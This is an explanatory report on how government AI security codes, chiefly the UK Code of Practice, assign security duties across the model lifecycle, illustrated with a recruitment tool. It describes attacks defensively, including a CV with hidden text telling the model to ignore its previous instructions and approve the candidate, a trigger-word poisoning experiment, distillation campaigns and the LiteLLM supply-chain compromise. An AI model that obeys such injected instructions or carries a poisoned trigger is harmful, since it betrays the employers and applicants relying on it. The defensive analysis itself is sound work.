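# How government codes of practice assign AI security duties across the model lifecycle

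## What an AI security code assigns, and why the assignment is difficult

An AI security code is a government document that sets out how organisations should protect AI systems from attack and who should carry out each task. The tasks span a system's whole life, from teaching staff about threats through testing and monitoring to deleting data and models once nobody uses them. Governments in Europe, Asia and North America have published such codes since 2023, and most are voluntary.

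AI security is the protection of AI models, data and systems from attack. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) treats it as a subset of cyber security. AI safety is wider and covers whether a system does harm, with or without an attacker. A medical chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose because its makers trained it badly has a safety fault. If the cause is an intruder who altered its training data, it also has a security fault. The UK government's consultation on the draft code, *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, left safety to other parts of government, along with the risks that AI poses to other computer systems. But it described cyber security as an essential precondition for safety, so the two overlap in practice. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (2024) drew much the same boundary in its guidelines on securing AI systems, and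 also left out fairness and transparency.

### The parts of an AI product and who holds them

An AI system is built around a model, a mathematical structure that turns inputs into outputs using patterns learned from examples, which are called training data. Training adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who copies the weights has in effect copied the model. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions, usually in plain language, that a developer places ahead of what the user types. An application programming interface (API) lets one program send requests to another, so a firm can use a model that runs on somebody else's computers without having a copy of the weights.

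One company rarely supplies all of this. For example, a tool that helps employers sift job applications might involve four organisations. A model maker trains a general language model on text from the web. A software firm pays for access through the API, writes a system prompt telling the model to score each CV against a job description, and connects the tool to the applicants' files. A data supplier sells the software firm old CVs and hiring decisions, which the firm uses to train the model further (fine-tuning). The employer buys the finished product. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), describes this kind of split as common in generative AI, where different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application. These four organisations also depend on other suppliers. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*,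 guidance that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre issued jointly with agencies of seven other countries, includes software libraries, hardware, infrastructure and outside services among the possible sources of problems.

Who can carry out a security duty depends largely on how the model maker releases the model. If the maker offers only an API, it sees incoming requests and can cut off an abusive account, while the software firm sees little of the model's internals. If the maker publishes the weights, both the software firm and attackers can run, inspect and alter the model on their own machines, and the maker no longer sees what anyone does with it.

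### Five attacks

Data poisoning means planting malicious data in a training set so that the model misbehaves. It can take very little material. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute to train 72 language models of between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text, each containing a trigger word followed immediately by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared, but 100 documents did not reliably have this effect. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Gibberish is a low-stakes fault, and the researchers do not know whether so few documents would work on larger models or for more damaging behaviour.

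In the recruitment example, the model maker and the data supplier have the best chance of keeping poisoned data out, because they choose the sources. They can check a download against a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. But as NCSC-NZ points out, a matching hash proves only that the file is the one the publisher released, so data poisoned before release passes the check. Staff further down the chain, at the software firm or the employer, are the most likely to notice a problem, when the tool starts to behave oddly, but they cannot inspect the model maker's training data to find the cause. The UK government assumes in its Code that poisoning will probably be discovered after training, "if at all". It therefore has developers record where they obtained public data and how they used it, so that if they later hear of a poisoned web page, they can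 check whether they trained on it.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the system will read, so the attacker needs no access to the training data or even to the system. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. David C explains that a language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. It has no built-in way to distinguish instructions from data, so developers may never fully eliminate the vulnerability.

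A model maker can train a model to favour its proper instructions over anything that looks like an instruction in the data, which makes an attack less likely to succeed. The software firm can provide firmer protection by limiting what the tool has permission to do. A tool that reads CVs from strangers and can also open personnel files gives every applicant a possible route to those files. David C recommends logging inputs, outputs and failed calls to other software, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the early failures leave traces. Without these logs, the employer's recruiters would see only a surprising name on the shortlist. Whoever runs the tool holds the logs, which may be the software firm or, if the tool runs on the employer's own servers, the employer.

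In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to work out its design or copy its abilities. NIST uses the term for working out the design, and cites researchers who recovered internal dimensions and one layer of commercial language models this way. The largest known campaigns have tried to copy abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

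The model maker can slow this down by limiting how fast an account may send queries. The UK government gives this control as an example in its Code, but NIST cautions that determined and well-funded attackers get round such limits. The maker can also spot suspicious accounts, but only in its own traffic. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies behind these campaigns spread their requests over several providers and platforms so that no single one would detect them. The three agencies advise model makers, cloud platforms and API resellers to compare records, because each may hold only a fragment of the evidence.

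Model inversion also works through queries, but it targets the training data. The attacker infers sensitive information about the records from the model's outputs. Someone could submit one invented CV after another to the recruitment tool, changing a detail each time, and learn from the scores how past employers had treated applicants with a particular illness. When it fine-tunes the model, the software firm could reduce the risk by removing fields it does not need. It could also use differential privacy, a mathematical method that limits how much anyone can learn about a single record. NIST notes that the method reduces accuracy, and that researchers have had poor results with it against attackers who want facts about a group, as in this example. The data supplier may know best which fields are sensitive, but it has no part in the training. Few people could notice the attack, because each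 query looks like ordinary use and the applicants in the old records never see the system.

Supply-chain tampering reaches a system through a component its builders got from someone else. One example is LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library that connects software to AI models. According to the maintainers' account, relayed by Neely (2026) in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, an attacker with stolen developer credentials pointed the official release process at a lookalike repository on 21 October 2026, and that process built, signed and published the result. The bad version stayed on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, for about two hours. It stole credentials and ran alongside any Python program on the machine, including programs that never used LiteLLM. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes the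 mechanism, which relied on hooks that Python runs at startup. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reported that the attackers also got malicious packages onto Docker, a platform for distributing ready-made software.

The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) traces the theft to a leaked master key that nobody had revoked, though the maintainers could have. A downstream software firm that checked the package's signature would have found it genuine. The firm's security staff might have noticed credentials leaving the network if they knew which machines had installed the update. An employer using the firm's product might never have heard of LiteLLM. Neely wrote that ten days after the attack, nobody knew how many systems had installed the bad version.

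The organisation that has the knowledge to detect an attack is therefore often not the one that can stop it. Companies have to share information before anyone can act, and they have reasons to withhold it. A model maker may regard its data sources as a trade secret, and a customer may not want to admit a breach. NCSC-NZ warns that working with third parties can blur shared responsibilities and leave gaps in security. One reason the UK government gave for writing its Code is that many organisations adopting AI do not clearly understand what security they should expect from developers.

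### Guidelines, codes, standards and laws

Governments can set out those expectations in documents that differ in force. A guideline is advice that readers adapt to their own circumstances. A code of practice is more definite. It lists what its publisher expects of each party, usually in numbered provisions, and an organisation can state that it follows the code. A technical standard comes from a standards body such as ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, where companies, governments and others agree the text by consensus. A standard is usually voluntary too, but its wording is precise enough for outside assessors to test a product against it. A law binds everyone within its scope, and a regulator or court can enforce it.

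The content of a voluntary code can later form the basis of a law or a standard. In 2018 the UK government published a code of practice for internet-connected consumer devices, and the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act later built on it to make security requirements compulsory. The government planned from the start to offer its voluntary AI code to ETSI as the basis of a global standard.

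Within a code or standard, the force of each provision depends on its verb. In the UK Code, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a possibility (the draft used "can" or "could" for possibilities). Because the Code is voluntary, "shall" binds only those who choose to follow it. An organisation that ignores a "shall" cannot properly claim to comply, but it breaks no law by that alone. The UK Code sets no test for disregarding a "should", but the convention for internet standards does, so there the word is stronger than in ordinary speech. Northwestern University's *Requirement Levels* states that a reader may have valid reasons to disregard a "should", but must first understand and weigh the full implications.

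ETSI's *Modal verbs terminology* rules out "must" except in direct quotation. ETSI permits requirements only in its standards and specifications, so its guides and technical reports cannot use "shall". The choice of verb can decide whether a duty achieves anything. Under the UK Code, the organisation that runs an AI system "shall" log what the system and its users do, but only "should" analyse those logs for signs of poisoning or intrusion. An operator that recorded an attack but never looked at the record would still have met the logging requirement.

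### Three ways of assigning a duty

A code must also assign each duty to someone. It can do this by type of organisation in the supply chain, as the UK government does with its five roles, including the developer and the system operator. Duties can then go to whoever controls the relevant part of the system, so the party that trains the model is responsible for the training data, and the party that runs the tool is responsible for its permissions and logs. This is difficult because real companies do not fit neatly into the roles. The software firm in the recruitment example adapts a model and may also run it for its customers, which would give it two sets of duties. It may also disagree with the employer about which of them is the operator.

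Another way is to divide the work among job roles within one organisation, an approach that appears in Singapore's guidance. For example, a data scientist might check the training data while the security team monitors the logs. This gives staff clearer instructions than a duty assigned to "the developer", which might be a company of ten thousand people. However, duties assigned this way can affect a supplier only through the employee who negotiates the contract.

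A code can also make a single party responsible for all of an AI system's security. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore addresses its guidelines to system owners, the organisations that adopt AI systems, and advises them to secure those systems throughout the lifecycle. This avoids disputes over who was responsible for a task. But the employer in the recruitment example would answer for a model it cannot inspect, and would need contractual assurances that it cannot check itself. A code could instead name the model maker, which controls the original training but not which files a customer lets the tool open.

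## The 2023 international guidelines for secure AI development

In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. The guidelines put most of the responsibility for security on a single party, the provider of the AI system. They are voluntary, and the UK government later based its Code of Practice on them.

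Published counts of the signatory countries differ. The guidelines list two lead agencies and 21 partners, a total of 23 organisations, as CISA (2023) reported. They come from 18 countries, including the UK and the US, since three of the organisations are American and Estonia, Japan and Poland have two each. The list in the NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* confirms this. However, Donelan (2024), then the UK's technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee in *Publication of the Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* that "18 other countries" had co-sealed the guidelines, which would make at least 19 with the UK.

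### Who counts as a provider

The NCSC defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A user supplies inputs and receives outputs. One company can be both, as in the recruitment example, where the software firm is a user of the model maker's API and a provider to the employer. The NCSC wrote the guidelines mainly for companies like this one, which build on hosted models or external APIs. It also urges data scientists, managers and risk owners to read them, but gives these groups few duties of their own.

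Most of the text describes in the present tense what a careful provider does, as in "You assess and monitor the security of your AI supply chains". The guidelines therefore lack the UK Code's systematic distinction between "shall" and "should", and a provider short of time cannot easily tell which guidelines matter most.

### Seventeen guidelines in four stages

The design stage has four guidelines. First, the provider makes its staff aware of threats, trains developers in secure coding and tells users about risks specific to AI. Second, it models the threats to the system by working out what would happen to users, organisations and society if a component failed or an attacker took it over. Third, it designs for security as well as performance, starting with whether AI suits the task. This includes scanning and isolating any model it imports, because loading a model can run code hidden in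 the file, and restricting any actions the system can take, such as changing files. Fourth, it weighs security when choosing a model, since a simpler model may do less but its outputs may be easier to explain and check.

The development stage also has four guidelines. The provider should hold its suppliers to the standards it applies to other software, and keep an alternative ready for critical systems. It should track its models, data, prompts and logs, and be able to restore them to a known good state. It should document where training data came from, what the system is for and how it might fail. It should also manage technical debt, meaning shortcuts that save time during development but cause problems later. In the LiteLLM attack, a record of what was installed where would have helped a software firm more than vetting the supplier, although restoring a clean version would not have recovered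 stolen credentials.

At deployment there are five guidelines:

- The provider secures its infrastructure, with access controls on APIs, models, data and training pipelines.
- It protects the model both from theft of the weights and from attackers who learn about it through queries. It also publishes cryptographic hashes so that others can check the files.
- It prepares for incidents, keeps offline backups and gives customers good audit logs at no extra charge.
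- It releases a system only after security testing, including red teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers.
- It makes safe use easy. Ideally the most secure setting is the only one, and otherwise it is the default.

The free audit logs would give customers such as the employer a chance to notice an attack themselves.

The last stage, operation and maintenance, has four guidelines. The provider should monitor the system's behaviour for sudden and gradual changes, and log its inputs as far as privacy law allows. It should turn on automatic updates by default, but test a major change to data, models or prompts as it would a new version, because any of these can alter how the system behaves. It should also share what it learns, and let outside researchers look for and report vulnerabilities.

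The guidelines have no end-of-life stage. They mention decommissioning once, in brackets under technical debt, where the NCSC asks that plans for retiring a system address risks to "future similar systems". The documentation guideline mentions how long to retain data. Neither passage includes advice to delete the weights or training data of a system no longer in use, or to tell customers that support has ended.

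### Responsibility for users further down the supply chain

The NCSC argues that end users and companies that build on someone else's component typically cannot see enough of a system, or lack the expertise, to understand and address its risks. Long supply chains also make it harder for end users to work out who is responsible for security. The NCSC concludes that whoever supplies an AI component should be responsible for the security of everyone who builds on it or uses it. It adds that building security in early avoids costly redesigns.

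A provider meets this responsibility by building in protections where it can. Where it cannot remove a risk, it tells its users what risk they and their own users are accepting and how to use the component securely. For example, a model maker cannot rule out prompt injection, so it would warn the software firm, which would then warn the employer.

The argument is convincing when customers use a product as delivered, but weaker when they change it. Suppose the employer runs the recruitment tool on its own servers and gives it access to personnel files so that it can compare applicants with current staff. Hidden instructions in a CV could then expose those files. Judged by visibility alone, the employer should be responsible, because it knows about the access and the software firm may not. But few recruiters would know that a CV can contain instructions to the tool, so the software firm should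 be responsible if the test is expertise.

Under the NCSC's advice, the firm should explain risky capabilities, require customers to opt in to them and state clearly which parts of security are the customer's job. If it did all this and the employer still opted in, the firm could have done little more except remove the option, which some customers may need. But the NCSC does not settle whether a clear warning ends the provider's responsibility or only reduces it.

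Altering the model raises a different problem. Suppose the model maker publishes its weights, and the software firm fine-tunes them in a way that weakens the model's resistance to injected instructions. The firm sells the result under its own name, so it is a provider and is responsible to the employer. This seems right, since the model maker cannot monitor or update the altered model. But only the model maker knows what was in the original training data, so if the tool later malfunctions, neither company may be able to tell on its own whether the original training or the fine-tuning caused the fault. The definition of a provider is even less helpful if the employer does the fine-tuning and the tool keeps the software firm's name, because the employer is then the only party that knows what changed but is not clearly a provider.

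### Guidance for organisations that run AI or supply its data

At the launch, Claire W wrote in *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI* that the NCSC and CISA would review the guidelines regularly. The two agencies have since joined others in publishing narrower documents for specific audiences. Most of the co-authors come from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US.

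*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its Five Eyes partners, expands on the deployment and operation stages. It is written for organisations that run AI systems built by someone else, on their own premises or in a private cloud. In its press release, the NSA (2024) named owners of national security systems and defence contractors as the intended readers. The guidance does not apply to organisations that only use a system that others run. The employer in the recruitment example would be covered if it ran the tool on its own servers, but not if its recruiters logged in to the software firm's website.

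The NSA tells these organisations to require a threat model from the system's main developer and to consider security when they negotiate contracts. They should inspect an imported model in a separate, secure environment before running it alongside their other systems. They should store the weights in isolation, and no one person should be able to access them alone. They should repeat the full evaluation whenever they install a new version of a model. The person responsible for the organisation's cyber security should also be responsible for the security of its AI.

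This is far more than customers are expected to do under the 2023 guidelines, though a defence contractor is more likely than most to have the staff for it. The work still depends on the developer's cooperation. The NSA advises checking a model's data sources "when available", and where a supplier cannot meet the organisation's standards, it asks only that the organisation understand and accept the risk. The NSA also covers deletion, which the 2023 guidelines neglect. It says an organisation should irretrievably delete components such as training models and cryptographic keys at the end of any process that exposes data or models, which may be long before the system is retired.

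The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the same partners except Canada, is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily operations, such as government agencies and infrastructure operators. Its ten general practices include tracking where data came from, encrypting it and securely erasing drives before reusing or retiring them. The NSA also gives separate tasks to data curators, who assemble datasets, and data consumers, the technical staff who build or run systems with data they did not produce.

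The division of duties between curator and consumer is clearest for split-view poisoning. Some large datasets are lists of web addresses, and the material at an address can change after the curator has checked it. An attacker can buy expired domains from the list and put poisoned material there. According to the NSA, gaining control of enough of a dataset to poison it often costs about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60. The defence works only if both parties do their part. The curator should publish a hash of every item and recheck the items periodically, and the consumer should compare the hashes when downloading and discard anything that does not match.

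Hashes do not help if an attacker alters the data before the curator copies it. Wikipedia publishes snapshots at known times, so someone could plant false edits just beforehand. The NSA cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The collector is responsible for countering this, and should randomise the order in which it copies pages or freeze edits long enough for reviewers to check them. Data crawled from the open web has no curator, and the NSA advises organisations that cannot check such data themselves not to use it for now.

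The developers of large general models should certify that their training data contained no known compromised material, and customers should be cautious about a model without this assurance. But a developer could honestly certify a poisoned dataset if it had not found the poison, and the NSA concedes that filtering at this scale is still a "best-effort endeavor". The NSA also suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples. That looks doubtful after the poisoning experiment by Anthropic and its partners, in which a tiny share of the training text was enough to poison a model.

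### Guidance on physical infrastructure and AI agents

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers the use of AI in computer systems that control physical equipment, such as those in a dam or a wastewater plant. Germany and the Netherlands joined the Five Eyes agencies in publishing it. It tells owners and operators of critical infrastructure to understand the risks of AI, consider whether they have a good reason to use it, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and failsafes. It also makes managing the role of vendors part of the owner's work.

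CISA lists some risks that a distant model maker could hardly manage. A model may become less accurate after a plant changes its production process. False alarms may distract operators, and staff who rely on AI may forget how to run the equipment by hand. Collecting sensor data in one place for training also gives an attacker material for planning a more damaging attack.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), another joint Five Eyes document, covers AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using other software with little human supervision. It identifies the main audience for the advice at each stage.

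| Stage | Main audience | Examples of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | Give each agent its own cryptographic identity; build in points where a person can interrupt it or must approve a step |
| Development | Developers and vendors | Test agents in an isolated environment; keep earlier versions to return to |
| Deployment | Vendors and operators | Start with little access and autonomy, then extend them; stop agents from altering logs |
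| Operation | Vendors and operators | Require human approval for high-impact actions; audit changes to agents' privileges |

Operators can also use the design and development advice when choosing a product, and developers can read the advice on later stages to make sure their products support the controls. But the Australian Cyber Security Centre does not define the three roles. Where vendors and operators share a stage, it mostly leaves them to work out who does what.

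One of its scenarios shows how much a customer's configuration can matter. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through it. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. The developer could have designed the agent to work with narrower permissions, but the operator granted the access and did not review it again. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would seem to rule out both the purchasing agent and a recruitment agent with access to personnel files.

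No section covers retiring an agent, but two pieces of advice would help with it. Operators should regularly compare their register of approved agents with the agents actually running, and credentials should expire when a job is finished.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that when several agents contribute to a decision, the organisation may be unable to tell which component or design choice caused an error. It tells organisations to define legal accountability in their policies and clearly assign responsibility for errors, but leaves them to decide who should be responsible.

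## The UK Code of Practice: its five roles and how they were chosen

The UK Code of Practice assigns nearly every task to a named type of organisation. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a draft on 15 May 2024, with 12 principles based on the NCSC's 2023 guidelines. The consultation document reported a survey of 350 businesses that had adopted AI or were considering it. Of these businesses, 47% had no security practices specific to AI, and another 13% were unsure. When asked whether they expected AI companies to build in particular security features, 39% of businesses said no and a third did not know.

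DSIT had considered other measures. It decided against advice for consumers because it did not think consumers should have to act first in the supply chain. It also dropped a guide that AI developers would complete to show customers how they had secured a product, because of the work involved and possible legal liability. In the recruitment example, the employer could have checked a document like this before buying.

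DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports 123 responses by the deadline of 9 August 2024, 68% of them from organisations. Many of these were trade or membership bodies, so a single response could represent hundreds of companies. DSIT published the final Code on 31 January 2025, with an implementation guide commissioned from Kainos, a software company. The final text has a thirteenth principle, on disposing of data and models. Few respondents had asked for this, but DSIT also wanted to align the Code with international definitions of the AI lifecycle, which can include end of life.

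### Who holds each role

The table applies the five roles to the recruitment tool.

| Role | Who it covers | In the recruitment example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anyone who creates or adapts an AI model or system | The model maker, and the software firm that fine-tunes the model |
| System Operator | An organisation that embeds or deploys AI in its own infrastructure, or does so for others under contract | The employer, if it runs the tool on its own servers |
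| Data Custodian | Whoever controls permissions for the data and its integrity, or sets policies for its use | The data supplier, for the old CVs |
| End-user | An employee or UK consumer who uses the system | The recruiters |
| Affected Entity | A person or technology that the system affects, whether or not they use it | The applicants |

One organisation can hold several roles, as scenarios in the UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* show. Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025) describes a technology company that builds a model for text, audio and images and sells access through an API, which makes it a Developer under the Code's definitions. In another scenario, a software company further trains an openly available model to detect fraud and hosts the result, so it is both a Developer and a System Operator.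 Mishcon de Reya's *A review of the UK government AI security guidance* gives the example of a hospital that builds a health-advice chatbot on an outside company's model. Although the hospital trains no model, it creates a system, so it appears to hold both roles too.

The Code also includes a table of common cases, which does not quite fit the Code's definitions. According to the table, a software vendor that creates AI and uses it in-house is likely to be both a Developer and a System Operator, but the table lists only Developer for any other organisation that does the same. The draft stated which role each type of organisation held, whereas the final version gives only the role it is "likely" to hold.

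The employer is harder to place if its recruiters just log in to the software firm's website. It has embedded nothing in its own infrastructure, which suggests that the software firm is the System Operator. But according to the table, an organisation that only uses third-party AI components is probably a System Operator too. On that reading, the employer would be responsible for keeping logs of a system that runs on someone else's computers.

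The Code is not meant for academics who create and test AI systems purely for research, as long as the systems will not be deployed. This exclusion depends on plans that may change. If a university later publishes a model's weights and a company deploys the model, the researchers may not have kept the records the Code expects of a Developer.

Vendors that sell models or components without developing or deploying them are also unlikely to be in scope, though DSIT expects them to follow its separate codes on software and cyber governance. A marketplace could therefore pass on a poisoned model with no duty under the AI Code to check it, leaving the buyer to do so.

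### The dispute over the roles

The draft had four roles: Developers, System Operators, Data Controllers and End-users. Of the 109 respondents who answered the question about them, 62% supported this approach and 29% did not. Support for the individual principles was much higher, between 83% and 90%. The most common comment on the roles, from both supporters and opponents, was that DSIT should add more groups, so not all of the 29% were against assigning roles.

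In *Cyber Security of AI Call for views*, Penketh (2024) compiled the response of BCS, a professional body for computing. The BCS panel wanted to add internal auditors and "Society at Large". In *Call for views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2024), the accountancy body ACCA proposed adding the firms that independently verify AI systems. ACCA expected these firms to use the Code as a benchmark but not to have duties under it. DSIT added neither auditors nor verifiers.

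The name "system operators" also drew an objection from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET). Its response, *DSIT: Call for views on the Cyber Security of AI*, said that people normally think of system operators as end users, and preferred "system integrators". The IET also asked who would hold each role for an autonomous vehicle. The end user of a self-driving tractor, for example, could be the person in the cab or the business that operates it. The final definitions do not address this question.

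"Data controller" drew the most specific criticism. In data protection law, a controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. DSIT had widened the term to cover any data an AI system needs, personal or not. techUK (2024), the trade association for the UK technology industry, warned that this would cause considerable confusion. A company with a dataset of photographs of machine parts might be a data controller under the Code but not in law. *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain*, from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, notes that developers and deployers of generative AI do not always fit neatly into the legal categories of controller and processor, even when they handle personal data.

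DSIT consulted the regulator, changed the term to "Data Custodian" and widened the definition to include anyone who sets the policies for using the data. Some techUK members had wanted to remove the role because a company in this role would often be a developer or operator too. Their view has some merit, since apart from the staff training expected of all organisations, only five of the final Code's 72 provisions give Data Custodians a duty by name, and they share four of those with other roles. Three other provisions only require Developers or System Operators to involve Data Custodians, for example when decommissioning a system.

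DSIT created the "Affected Entities" role because "end-user" did not cover people and technologies that an AI system affects without their using it. But the published definition describes individuals and technologies that are "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output. Read literally, this excludes a job applicant whom an AI system rejects and includes almost everyone who has nothing to do with the system. This is probably a drafting mistake. NIST's *Appendix A*, which lists the people involved with AI systems, has a very similar definition that covers those "directly or indirectly affected", and the sentence that follows is almost identical in both documents. DSIT probably meant "indirectly" or "not only directly", although it repeated "not directly affected" in its response to the consultation.

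The mistake has limited practical effect because only one provision mentions Affected Entities. It recommends that Developers and System Operators support End-users and Affected Entities during and after a security incident, with the details set out in contracts with End-users. However, a rejected applicant normally has no contract with anyone in the chain.

The position of End-users is less certain in the final Code than in the draft. The draft stated that they were "not expected or required to implement this Code", though techUK still found their responsibilities unclear. DSIT removed the statement, explaining that some respondents thought certain end-users had clear responsibilities. In the final text, End-users and the other three working roles "shall" protect sensitive data against unauthorised access. This is reasonable for a recruiter who handles CVs, but less so for a member of the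 public using a shop's chatbot, who also counts as an End-user and has probably never heard of the Code.

DSIT changed the definition of a Developer to include anyone who adapts a model or system, to reflect how people use open-source models. A techUK member had suggested the narrower "creating or further training", to separate companies that retrain a model from those that only connect one to their software. Under that wording, a firm that only writes a system prompt and links the model to its files could argue that it was not a Developer of the model, although it might still have created a system. "Adapting" makes this harder to argue, and in a footnote to its response DSIT also counts those who "combine" models and applications as developers.

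ACCA was more worried about handovers than about definitions. An AI system often connects to other software with its own developer, and ACCA feared that neither the developers nor the System Operator would take on some security tasks. The IET wanted DSIT to state that nobody could transfer their duties, or the risks, to another party. DSIT did not adopt that rule, but it divided several shared tasks more clearly, especially those involving communication. The draft required Developers to tell End-users how the system might use their data. The final Code gives this duty to System Operators and requires an outside Developer to provide them with the information. The recruiters would then hear from the organisation that runs the tool. This is easier to arrange, but it relies on the Developer passing on everything relevant.

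### What changed between the draft and the final Code

DSIT also asked whether the actions it had assigned were detailed enough to improve security. Of 107 respondents, 45% said yes, 32% said no and 23% did not know. Those who said yes were the largest group but less than half of respondents, though DSIT described the result as a majority in favour. Even among those who said yes and explained their answer, the most common request was for more detail, such as sub-provisions and guidance.

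DSIT kept the Code short and put the extra detail in the implementation guide because it did not want to be prescriptive. The guide offers examples, and organisations can meet the provisions in other ways. This lets a small company choose a cheaper method, but makes it harder for a customer to tell whether a supplier has done enough.

Several changes made the Code less demanding. DSIT removed the requirement to review security training at least every six months. It also removed a recommendation to use red teaming, noting that no agreed international framework for red teaming existed. Developers and Data Controllers would originally have had to validate that public training data did not compromise security, but the final Code instead requires Developers to record where the data came from. Recording the source does not keep poisoned data out, although the Code still includes a general duty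 to check and clean data.

Two other duties, publishing cryptographic hashes and giving End-users guidance on the system, changed from recommendations to requirements. The duty to restore a system to a known good state weakened from "shall" to "should".

Most principles are also labelled with the roles they "primarily" apply to. For principle 2, on secure design, the draft listed only System Operators. techUK pointed out that the principle also contained requirements for Developers and Data Controllers. DSIT added Developers but not Data Custodians, who still have a duty under the principle. For principle 9, on testing, the draft listed only Developers. DSIT added System Operators because the final text requires them to test a system before deployment.

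The labels are still an unreliable guide. The label for principle 7, on supply chains, includes Data Custodians, although the principle's provisions no longer mention them. Principle 10, on communication with End-users, no longer has a label. An organisation that used the labels to decide which principles to read could miss some of its duties.

### The objection to a new national code

Most of the members who contributed to techUK's response saw no need for a new national code. They argued that AI is a form of software, in both its creation and its deployment, so the government should encourage companies to apply existing standards to it, such as ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, and add controls for AI only where those standards fall short. They also thought a separate code would spread scarce specialists more thinly. It would burden companies that also had to follow the government's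 draft code for software vendors, because the two codes were organised almost completely differently.

techUK also objected to the form of the document. By the conventions of British standards, a code of practice contains recommendations, so a text full of requirements is really a standard. Yet members thought the draft lacked the practical detail and maturity that an international standard needs.

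DSIT replied that 80% of the 116 respondents to this question supported its plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard. It promised to keep working with other standards bodies, but preferred ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. In the final Code, the government argued that AI differs from other software because it is exposed to attacks such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, and because organisations manage its data differently. It told readers to treat the Code as an addendum to the code of practice for software, and listed related standards and publications under most of the principles.

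This does not fully answer techUK's argument. The consultation asked about the code and the standard in one question, so respondents who wanted only an international standard could not choose that option. techUK had argued that existing standards could be extended to cover the risks specific to AI, and had not denied that those risks exist.

Other arguments for a new document are stronger. Adam Leon Smith, an AI standards expert on the BCS panel, told Penketh that machine-learning models had no accepted security baseline comparable to the one for a Windows server. DSIT's business survey also suggests that existing standards had not led many companies to adopt security practices for AI. But some techUK members pointed out that a voluntary code might not reach those companies either.

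### How the provisions fall by stage

The final Code has 72 provisions, counting each numbered requirement or recommendation once. ETSI (2025) gives the same total for the technical specification it developed from the Code.

| Stage | Principles | Provisions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1–4 | 26 | 36% |
| Development | 5–9 | 31 | 43% |
| Deployment | 10 | 5 | 7% |
| Maintenance | 11–12 | 8 | 11% |
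| End of life | 13 | 2 | 3% |

Nearly four-fifths of the provisions come under design and development. This fits the government's "secure by design" policy that a technology's makers should build security into it from the start. It also leaves very few instructions on retiring a system.

The number of provisions at each stage does not measure how much work the stage involves. One design provision recommends sending staff security updates through several channels, such as newsletters. One of the two end-of-life provisions covers deleting data and configuration details whenever an organisation decommissions a model or system, a task that could take months. Some provisions also contain more than one duty, or combine a requirement with a recommendation.

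A provision's place in the Code also doesn't always match when someone has to act on it. techUK noted that the draft's development provisions on restoring a system and disclosing vulnerabilities were really about operation. In the final Code, the design and development stages include provisions on disaster recovery plans, restoring a known good state, vulnerability disclosure, incident plans, warning users before a model update and continuously monitoring infrastructure. If DSIT had put those six under maintenance, that stage would have 14 provisions instead of 8.

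## The UK Code on design and development: from threat awareness to testing

Principles 1 to 9 contain 57 of the Code's 72 provisions, and 40 of those 57 include at least one "shall". All six provisions on supply chains are requirements, compared with one of the five on human oversight. The table also compares each principle's label with the roles that have duties in the text.

| Principle | Provisions with a "shall" | Roles on the label | Where the text differs |
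|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Staff awareness | 4 of 5 | Developers, System Operators, Data Custodians | No difference |
| 2. Secure design | 8 of 9 | Developers, System Operators | Data Custodians also have a duty |
| 3. Threats and risks | 5 of 7 | Developers, System Operators | No difference |
| 4. Human responsibility | 1 of 5 | Developers, System Operators | No difference |
| 5. Assets | 6 of 7 | Developers, System Operators, Data Custodians | End-users also have a duty |
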